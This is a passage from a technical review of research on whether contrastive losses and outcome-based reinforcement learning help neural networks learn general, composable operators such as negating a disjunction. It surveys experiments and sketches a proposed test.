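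The closest negatives are not always enough. Poesia, Dong and Goodman (2021), in *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains*, trained a small recurrent network to solve school mathematics problems step by step. Their InfoNCE loss raised the score of the step that led to a solution above the scores of the alternatives. The network solved 92.5% of new linear equations when the negatives included all the alternatives from its search, but 76.5% when they included only direct alternatives to the steps in the solution. The second set of negatives was both smaller and closer to the solution steps, so either difference could explain the drop.

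Its representations also captured more than spelling. By using them to find each equation's nearest neighbour, the researchers matched 90.5% of 42 equations from an online course to the right section, compared with 71.4% when they counted character edits. However, the solver's training and test equations came from the same 290 templates with different numbers, so its high score does not show that it could handle a new combination of operations.

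Writing hard negatives according to a fixed rule can also create a new shortcut. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) studies models that match images with captions. Such models often ignore which adjective belongs to which noun, because the individual words in a long caption are usually enough to find the right image. Many earlier methods therefore added negatives with swapped or replaced words. Pham and colleagues instead added short positives such as "a red couch". Many images contain both a couch and something red, so the model has to connect the two words.

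The table shows accuracy on captions with swapped words. In the first test, the correct caption must score higher than the wrong one. In the second, both the correct caption and a reworded version of it must score higher than the wrong one, which would happen about 33% of the time with random scores.

| Model | One correct wording | Two correct wordings |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with ordinary further training | 69.7% | 49.8% |
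| SigLIP with short phrases | 73.1% | 55.2% |
| DAC-LLM, trained with hard negatives | 74.6% | 32.2% |

The two versions of SigLIP had the same training data, so the comparison is fair. DAC-LLM differs in other ways, but it fell to chance, as one would expect of a model that had learned to detect altered captions without learning what they mean. A network trained on formulas could likewise learn how the researchers construct their negatives.

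Positives can also cause problems if the change that creates them alters the logic. Deleting a clause from an unsatisfiable formula, for example, can make it satisfiable. In *Augment with Care*, Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022) used contrastive training before teaching networks to decide whether Boolean formulas are satisfiable, and found that it worked well only if the changes preserved the answer. With such changes, the networks matched the accuracy of fully supervised training while using 1% of the labels, and their representations transferred better to larger problems of unfamiliar kinds. This is encouraging for logic, but satisfiability is a coarse property, since the formulas a and NOT a are both satisfiable but have opposite truth tables.

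### Shared representations and new combinations

A network may learn a shared representation for each familiar case and still fail when the cases combine. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested this with images in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. They trained networks to classify clean images and images with one of six changes, such as blurring, rotation or inverted colours. A contrastive loss pulled together the representations of the same image under different single changes. They then tested the networks on images with two to six changes at once, in 160 combinations.

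This improved accuracy on the combinations only slightly. Networks that represented the single changes more similarly were not generally more accurate on the combinations. A modular network, with a separate part to undo each change, did better in almost every comparison. But it had a large advantage, because the researchers identified which changes each test image contained and applied the matching parts in order. Its results also varied widely between training runs.

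The title sets modularity against invariance, which is a little misleading because Mason and colleagues also used a contrastive loss to train the modules. Each module learned to turn the representation of a changed image into that of the clean one. The loss was therefore more useful for training a reusable step than for only making the final representations similar. For NOT, this suggests applying the loss to the operator's input and output, as well as to whole formulas.

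Architecture also mattered in an older experiment with Boolean formulas. In *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*, Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2016) trained small networks to give similar vectors to formulas with the same truth table. Their loss resembles a contrastive one, but compares each formula with a learned vector for every truth table in the training data. They tested the networks on formulas whose truth tables were absent from training. The score is the percentage of a formula's five nearest neighbours that have the same truth table, adjusted for cases with fewer than five possible matches.

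| Operators, with three variables | Recurrent network | Simple tree network | EqNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 30.9 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| The same plus XOR and implication | 17.2 | 15.7 | 58.1 |

Allamanis and colleagues designed EqNet to follow a formula's tree and to use the same two-layer network wherever a given operator appears. The design therefore guaranteed a single network for NOT. An extra loss encouraged each part of a formula to be predictable from the parts around it. EqNet did only a little worse when the test formulas were more complex than those in training, but most of its errors involved XOR or implication. The researchers also tried a loss that compared pairs of formulas directly, as the hypothesis proposes, and found training very unstable.

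### Analogies with XOR, OR and AND

*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test. Each question showed three pictures that followed one of four relations: XOR, OR, AND or a steady progression. The relation applied to one of seven properties, such as line colour or the number of shapes. The network then saw two more pictures and had to choose which of four answers completed the same relation, usually in another property.

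In ordinary training, the wrong answers had random values of the right property. Most random values complete no relation, so a network could pick the only answer that completed a relation without using the first three pictures. A network that never received those pictures reached 97% accuracy. In contrastive training, every wrong answer completed a different relation, and the same network reached only 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

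This change also improved generalisation. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose wrong answers all completed some relation.

| Unfamiliar part of the test | Random wrong answers in training | Contrasting wrong answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| A new pairing of two familiar properties | 58% | 83% |
| A property absent from training | about 60% | about 80% |
| New values between familiar ones | 45% | 93% |

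These tests favour the contrastive network because they use the same kind of wrong answers it trained on. On an even mix of both kinds of wrong answer, its advantage on new pairings was smaller but still clear, at 90% against 79%. Three other architectures also improved.

Hill and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced the pictures with numbers and the relations with functions such as minimum and sum. Accuracy on new pairings was 89% with contrasting answers and 25%, or chance, with random ones. Researchers do not always know the relevant functions, so the team also generated many random wrong answers and trained only on those the network scored highest. Accuracy was 77% with this method, but fell to 43% when they removed every candidate that happened to fit another function.

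The loss in these experiments has the same form as InfoNCE with the three wrong answers as negatives, but it compares complete answers, so it does not directly require every XOR to have the same representation. The test is also easier than putting NOT before OR, because no question required the network to pass the output of one operator to another. The network could have handled a new pairing with a separate XOR for each property, as long as it recognised which relation the first pictures followed. The results on unfamiliar properties are better evidence of a shared XOR, though one of those properties, shape colour, resembles line colour, which was in training.

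### A decisive experiment

The formulas and held-out patterns from Langedijk and colleagues would suit a direct test, since their ordinary transformer failed on NOT before OR. Four versions of that transformer would have the same size, training formulas and number of steps. All would learn to write satisfying assignments, and three would also have a contrastive loss:

| Version | Positive | Negatives |
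|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | – | – |
| Scrambled pairs | A random formula | Random formulas |
| Easy negatives | An equivalent formula | Random formulas |
| Hard negatives | An equivalent formula | Formulas with the same symbols but different truth tables |

For example, the anchor could be NOT (a AND b), its positive (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and a hard negative (NOT a) AND b. In this dataset's operator-first notation, the anchor is NOT, AND, a, b and the negative is AND, NOT, a, b. Both contain the same symbols, so an encoder that only records which symbols appear cannot tell them apart. The researchers would have to generate the negatives in several ways, so that the network could not identify them by learning to recognise one method.

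The training pairs must not contain NOT before OR, the combination held out for testing. This rules out the most obvious positive for (NOT a) AND (NOT b), which is NOT (a OR b). That pair belongs in a separate experiment, because success after training on it would not show that the network could handle an unseen combination.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance which vector represents a formula, since a transformer has one for every symbol. The vector at the outermost operator is a reasonable choice, because a later operator could take its input there. They should choose the temperature and the weight of the contrastive loss without looking at the held-out pattern, and train each version from many random starting points. Repeating the test with NOT before AND and NOT before XOR would show whether a gain was specific to OR. The chains of two operators from *Transformers Can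 Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) would provide a second task that requires little extra work.

The hypothesis predicts that hard negatives will raise accuracy on formulas with NOT before OR well above that of the other three versions, without reducing accuracy on ordinary formulas. If easy negatives help just as much, the benefit comes from linking equivalent formulas, and matching the symbols adds nothing. If scrambled pairs also help, the extra loss is probably just regularising the network.

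A network trained with hard negatives might also give NOT (a OR b) and (NOT a) AND (NOT b) similar vectors but still output a wrong assignment for the first. It would then have learned to recognise the operation without using this to produce its answers. Activation patching could test this by replacing the vector for NOT (a OR b) with the one for (NOT a) AND (NOT b), which the network can already solve.

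## Does reinforcement learning favour general operators?

Reinforcement learning favours a general procedure over a shortcut if the model already uses the procedure some of the time and the procedure earns more reward on the training problems. If either condition fails, rewarding right answers does not favour the general procedure. Most of the evidence concerns procedures that models write out in steps, which are easier to observe than operators inside a network.

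### Imitating solutions and earning rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate solutions that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each one. With *outcome-based* rewards, that is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the steps looked like. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the two objectives like this:

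- Supervised fine-tuning maximises Σ log π(y | x).
- Reinforcement learning maximises Σ E[R(x, y)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and R is the reward. The supervised sum runs over the supplied solutions. In the other sum, E is an average over the solutions the model itself would write.

A model trained to imitate solutions to parity problems learns to answer without steps if those solutions contain only the answer. A model rewarded for correct answers can write steps if they help, but it can also keep a faulty method that happens to give the right answer.

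The reward for a single attempt is 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient of its own. Changing the weights slightly does, however, change how often the model writes each solution. Policy-gradient methods use this fact. If J is the average reward, then

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

Each rewarded attempt shifts the weights to make that attempt more likely. Most of the experiments below use a version of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Attempts that do worse than average become less likely.

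### Choosing between two strategies

Suppose a model has two ways to answer questions about a XOR b. The general procedure applies XOR correctly. The shortcut treats XOR as OR, which is wrong only when a and b are both 1. If all four inputs are equally common, the procedure earns an average reward of 1 and the shortcut earns 0.75. A model that uses the procedure with probability p earns

J = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.75.

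In the simplest case, a single weight θ controls the choice through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p). The push towards the general procedure is therefore

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(1 − 0.75).

| Probability of using the procedure | Push if the shortcut earns 0.75 | Push if the shortcut earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
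| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0 |

A model that never uses the procedure gets no push towards it, and a model that uses it 1% of the time gets a push about 25 times weaker than one that uses it half the time. There is also no push if the training problems never set both a and b to 1, because the shortcut then gets full reward. For the same reason, the transformers that failed on NOT before OR would not have learned to handle it from rewards on the same training formulas.

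*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version. The push towards any feature of a solution, such as a particular step, is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in success rate between solutions with and without that feature.

Reinforcement learning can also push a model away from a general procedure, because the procedure earns full reward only if the model carries it out correctly. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves a five-step problem only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Training would then favour a shortcut that earns an average reward of 0.75. On one-step problems, the general procedure would earn 0.9, so training would favour it if the shortcut still earned 0.75.

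### Parity with a few worked examples

A small transformer trained on parity behaves much like the model in this example. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-layer network trained from scratch on 50-bit strings. In a quarter of the training examples, the answer listed the running parity after every bit, while the rest gave only the final parity.

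The network learned to reproduce this mixture. When the researchers sampled its answers at random, about 25% were long and correct, and the rest were short and correct half the time. Its accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. When it always chose the most likely next symbol, it gave only short answers and scored about 50%, even after 12.8 million training examples. The researchers then rewarded correct final answers instead. Within a few rounds, its accuracy when choosing the most likely symbols rose to 100%, and its answers grew from one symbol to 50.

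The simplest method they tried, called STaR, trains the network on its own correct attempts. All the long answers pass this filter, but only half of the short ones do. If the share of long answers was p, after one round it is

2p/(1 + p).

The odds of a long answer double every round, so the share of long answers, p, rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. The network generates one symbol at a time, and all of the long answers but only half of the short ones begin with the first bit of the string. Among answers that begin this way, long ones are therefore the majority once p exceeds one third, and the network starts to favour them. Even if only 1% of the answers were long at first, p would exceed one third after six rounds.

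The rewards made the network use a method that it had already learned by imitation. Imitation alone also taught the network parity when more than about a third of the examples included the steps. All the test strings had the training length of 50 bits, so the experiment did not test length generalisation. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern when small networks learned to multiply five-digit numbers, where switching to rewards could raise accuracy from about 0% to 100%.

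### A proof that depends on easy examples

Rewards can also select a step-by-step method that the network was never shown. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove this for a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax in its attention. The input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names a starting point. The network writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

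Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task at every length in a single step. The limit on shallow solutions for non-solvable semiautomata rests on the same conjecture. With written steps, the network can walk straight to the end of the right chain or wander back and forth along it for a long time, and both methods can earn almost full reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the straight walk if a fraction c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the network moves forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step from any starting point, including points further from the end than any in training. But if every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially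 with n.

This is because the untrained network sometimes jumps to the other chain. When it starts far from an end, it almost certainly jumps before it gets there, so it ends up on the right chain about half the time. Moving forward slightly more often hardly changes this. When it starts close to an end, one or two good steps are enough to earn the reward, so the network can learn from them.

The result depends partly on the theorem's assumptions. The network starts with a slight preference for moving forward, and its initial weights treat all points alike. Training preserves this symmetry, so the network has the same chances of moving forward, moving back or changing chains wherever it is. Learning a good step near the end therefore improves its steps everywhere, whereas an ordinary network could learn different rules for different places. The theorem also requires the remaining training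 problems to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

The researchers also tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, where a model must find the value of one variable. A problem's difficulty is roughly how much reasoning it requires. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with 3 billion weights, and a second model that had trained on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind.

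| Model | Difficulty of rewarded problems | Difficulty of test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Trained on easier solutions | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Trained on easier solutions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Trained on easier solutions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

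Both models did much better on hard problems after training on a mixture of easier problems than after training on hard problems alone. Easy examples still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels constant, so the benefit did not come only from variety. Training on very easy problems alone failed, although the idealised network in the proof would have succeeded with the same training. One would expect this if real networks don't automatically apply a step learned in one place everywhere else.

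### Rewarding skills separately or together

Composing skills is closer to the problem of putting NOT before OR. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied it with functions that transform strings, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights. The model first learned the individual functions. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, it could solve unseen combinations, including combinations of more than two. The ability also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

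The rewarded problems had to include combinations. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Kong and colleagues measured this on 24 of the same string functions. They took one model that had already imitated solutions with three functions, gave it 300 steps of further training, and tested it on unseen combinations of four:

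| Further training | Accuracy on four functions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Rewards on single functions | 14.8% |
| Rewards on combinations of three | 42.6% |

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures. A single-skill problem might ask a model to insert 4 at a certain position in the list 1, 2, 3. A composed problem asks for a series of insertions and deletions, each applied to the previous result. The researchers trained three pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion weights on inputs of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30.

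Rewarding the model for single operations improved those operations but helped little or not at all on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while rewarding it for sequences improved both. The gap was largest on problems where several lines of calculation branch off and later merge. After training on single operations, the model performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the composed problems quickly fell to almost zero as they got longer. Training on composed problems helped a lot, but accuracy still dropped steeply with length.

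Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over a long series of operations. A series also produces intermediate states that single-operation problems may never contain. Similarly, rewarding a network for computing NOT a and a OR b separately would not reward it for passing the value of a OR b to NOT.

Larger models benefit from composed problems too. *Composition-RL* joins two existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports accuracy on chains of three problems after training on chains of two, compared with training on the original problems:

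| Weights | Original problems | Chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models could already solve many chains of three after ordinary reinforcement learning, so composed training strengthened an ability that they partly had.

The shape of a problem can matter as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers and expression trees of unfamiliar shapes, but it remained weak on trees that were deeper on the right, even at the same overall depth. A general procedure for combining expressions should not depend on which side is harder.

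### The model must sometimes succeed

A model can't learn even from composed problems if every attempt fails. Krishnamurthy and colleagues controlled which strategies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had learned before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In *evaluation* problems, the model applies several operations to a known number. In *inversion* problems, it receives the result and must find the starting number.

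A forward strategy follows the operations in order, which suits evaluation, while a backward strategy undoes them one at a time, which suits inversion. The supplied solutions had two to five steps and used the forward strategy, the backward one, or a random choice between them. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies in the supplied solutions | Accuracy before rewards | Accuracy after rewards |
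|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on inversion problems because it had no better strategy for rewards to reinforce. The model with both strategies quickly learned which to use for each type of problem. Rewards can also make a model better at carrying out a strategy it already has. The backward-only model's accuracy on the longer inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%, though it remained poor at evaluation.

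A further experiment chained these problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. When the supplied solutions included chains of two problems, rewarding the model on chains of three to five greatly improved its accuracy on them. When the supplied solutions included no chains, the same rewards produced no improvement, although the model could solve the problems separately.

Training on a few short combinations is not always enough for reinforcement learning to succeed on longer ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on chains of one and two string functions, then rewarded it for solving chains of five. It never solved one, so it received no reward, even when allowed to generate twice as many symbols.

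They solved this by having the network apply each function separately and pass its own output to the next. A program assembled the results into complete solutions, and the network briefly trained to imitate them before reinforcement learning resumed. Its accuracy then improved steadily, even though only 77% of the assembled solutions were correct. Imitation only had to make correct attempts common enough to earn some reward. Direct reinforcement learning did work on a Python task that Qwen3.5-2B could sometimes solve already, reaching 54.3%. Adding the same preparation reached 55.6% with half the generation budget.

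Partial credit is another way to get learning started. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, programming puzzles in a language invented for the experiment. The model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each, and rewarding only complete solutions had no effect. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests that each program passed, but this alone produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, accuracy stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

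Sun and colleagues also rewarded models for writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training covered rotating containers and rotating objects separately, and the test combined them. The models made solid gains on these combinations, though smaller ones when the combinations were complicated, and mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution. The gains contrast with the data-structure experiments, where training on single skills helped little with composed problems. One possible reason is that a program can handle a rotating container and a rotating object in separate pieces of code, so neither piece has to use the other's result.

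An earlier set of mathematics problems gave a less favourable result. According to *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together. Training had excluded every problem that combined the two.

### Does imitation only memorise?

People in this debate often cite a 2025 paper by Chu and others, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The title is a fair summary of some later results but too strong as a general rule.

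Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested the idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented biographies. The model had to answer questions by combining facts stored in its weights with new facts in its input. For example, it might read who a company's chief editor is, then recall that person's business partner. One version learned by imitating answers to these combined questions, and another by imitating answers that used only stored facts or only new ones. The table gives their accuracy on combined questions before any reinforcement learning.

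| Supplied answers | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and new facts separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Imitation taught this model to recombine familiar relations, but not to extend the method to relations absent from its training questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the fall to 18.4% that imitation relies on memorisation, but a model that had only memorised sequences would not score 76.3% on new ones.

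Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the two skills separately, but barely improved the model that had already imitated combined answers. The separately trained model also did better on unfamiliar relations at every amount of data tested. The imitation model did slightly better on familiar sequences when it had imitated answers to more than 70% of the combined questions.

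Other comparisons favour rewards on unfamiliar problems. He and colleagues trained a model to imitate program-generated, step-by-step solutions to their data-structure problems. It did well on familiar lengths but much worse on longer ones, where the rewarded model did better. In one experiment by Kong and colleagues, adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy on familiar combinations of three functions from 83% to 98%, and on unseen ones from 22% to 55%. However, adding reinforcement learning also meant more training in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards.

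Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) compared reinforcement learning with *rejection fine-tuning* in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, then asked it to reduce a string to a single letter. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final letter, while in rejection fine-tuning the model imitated its own successful attempts at the same problems. This comparison was fairer because both methods used the model's own solutions and the same test of success.

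The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it had to combine steps. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid combined step turns "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step the model wrote.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving. Both methods found valid combined steps. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many invalid ones, because a solution can contain an invalid step and still end with the right answer, and imitating that solution reinforces the invalid step too. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so a step that is more common in failures than in successes becomes less likely. This favours reliable steps, though it would not remove an invalid step that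 always led to the right answer.

The valid combined steps are computational shortcuts that save steps without changing the result. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they used the pretrained model Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The new steps also worked with different variables and on one type of simplification that training had never required. This is the most direct evidence that rewards can make a model's handling of logic more general, although Qwen3-4B had already learned a good deal of logic in pretraining.

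### New skills or amplified ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates skills or only makes a model use existing ones more often. As Sun and colleagues describe the dispute, Yue and others found in 2025 that a model without reinforcement learning could match or beat the trained version if both had many attempts at each problem. Wu and others argued on theoretical grounds that the original model limits what the trained model can do. By contrast, the paper on ProRL, a reinforcement learning method, reported gains on puzzles that the original model did poorly on.

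Both sides often rely on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to 90%, but its pass@128 would improve far less. Yuan and colleagues raise the related objection that the sceptical conclusion holds only for tasks where the original model already has a decent pass@k.

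A model that fails every attempt may still have the skill. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. For true-or-false questions, pass@k is almost useless, because ten random guesses will include the right answer 99.9% of the time.

Differences in what the models had learned beforehand explain much of the remaining conflict:

| Experiment | Composition before rewards | Rewarded problems | Did composition improve? |
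|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | General pretraining, then single functions | Two functions | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains of stored facts or of new facts | Chains that mix both | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of two parts | Three to five parts | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Separate problems only | Three to five parts | No |
| Shin and colleagues | Chains of up to two functions | Five functions | No |
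| He and colleagues | General pretraining | Single operations | Little |

The second row matters because Cheng and colleagues call their starting skills atomic, yet each training question already required a chain of two to five facts. Their model could therefore already follow a chain and had to learn to combine two sources of facts. This makes their result easier to reconcile with that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model had never trained on a chain of separate problems and didn't learn to solve one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result is in tension with the results on string functions. Those functions may have been easier to chain, since a pretrained model has seen a lot of code in which one function's output is another's input.

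Ma and Anand (2026) side with the sceptics in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They studied how pretrained models with 4 to 32 billion weights write small programs. A handful of supplied examples that the models could not solve by a shortcut taught them composition, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

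The two-strategy formula suggests that whether an ability is "new" or "amplified" is partly a matter of degree. Rewards cannot reinforce a procedure that the model never tries. But if a model can perform every step and combines them correctly only once in a million attempts, making that success reliable gives it an ability it lacked in practice. Rewards for easier problems or partial solutions can also change the weights so that the model can solve problems it previously had no chance of solving, as they did for the puzzles in the invented language. The evidence supports reinforcement learning as a way to assemble and strengthen steps the model can already perform. It gives much less support for the idea that rewards will produce an operator when the model has none of its parts.

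### Written procedures and internal operators

Most of these models are far larger than the networks that failed on NOT before OR. They have 1.5 to 32 billion weights, while the transformer that Langedijk and colleagues trained has about 1.8 million. The larger models were also pretrained on large amounts of text that almost certainly included negated disjunctions, so their success does not show that a small network would learn to negate an OR from rewards. The parity network, the six-layer transformer for string functions and the string-rewriting model are closer comparisons because researchers trained them from scratch.

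Writing out steps can also remove the need for the internal operator that the earlier tests were meant to detect. Given NOT (a OR b), a model can write down the value of a OR b and then apply NOT to the written 0 or 1, so it never has to pass an unwritten value from one operator to another. This is a general procedure if the model follows it reliably, but the model might still fail when it has to answer without writing out steps.

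Kong and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that reinforcement learning splits solutions into reusable modules. They report that a model trained only on combinations of three functions became 43.7 percentage points more accurate on single functions after reinforcement learning. Reusable modules could explain this gain, but so could a separate method learned for single functions. Activation patching could test which explanation is right. Researchers could replace the internal value of one function's output before the model writes it down, then check whether every function that might come next uses the new value correctly. If the functions did so only after reinforcement learning, the rewards would have changed the internal computation as well as the written method.
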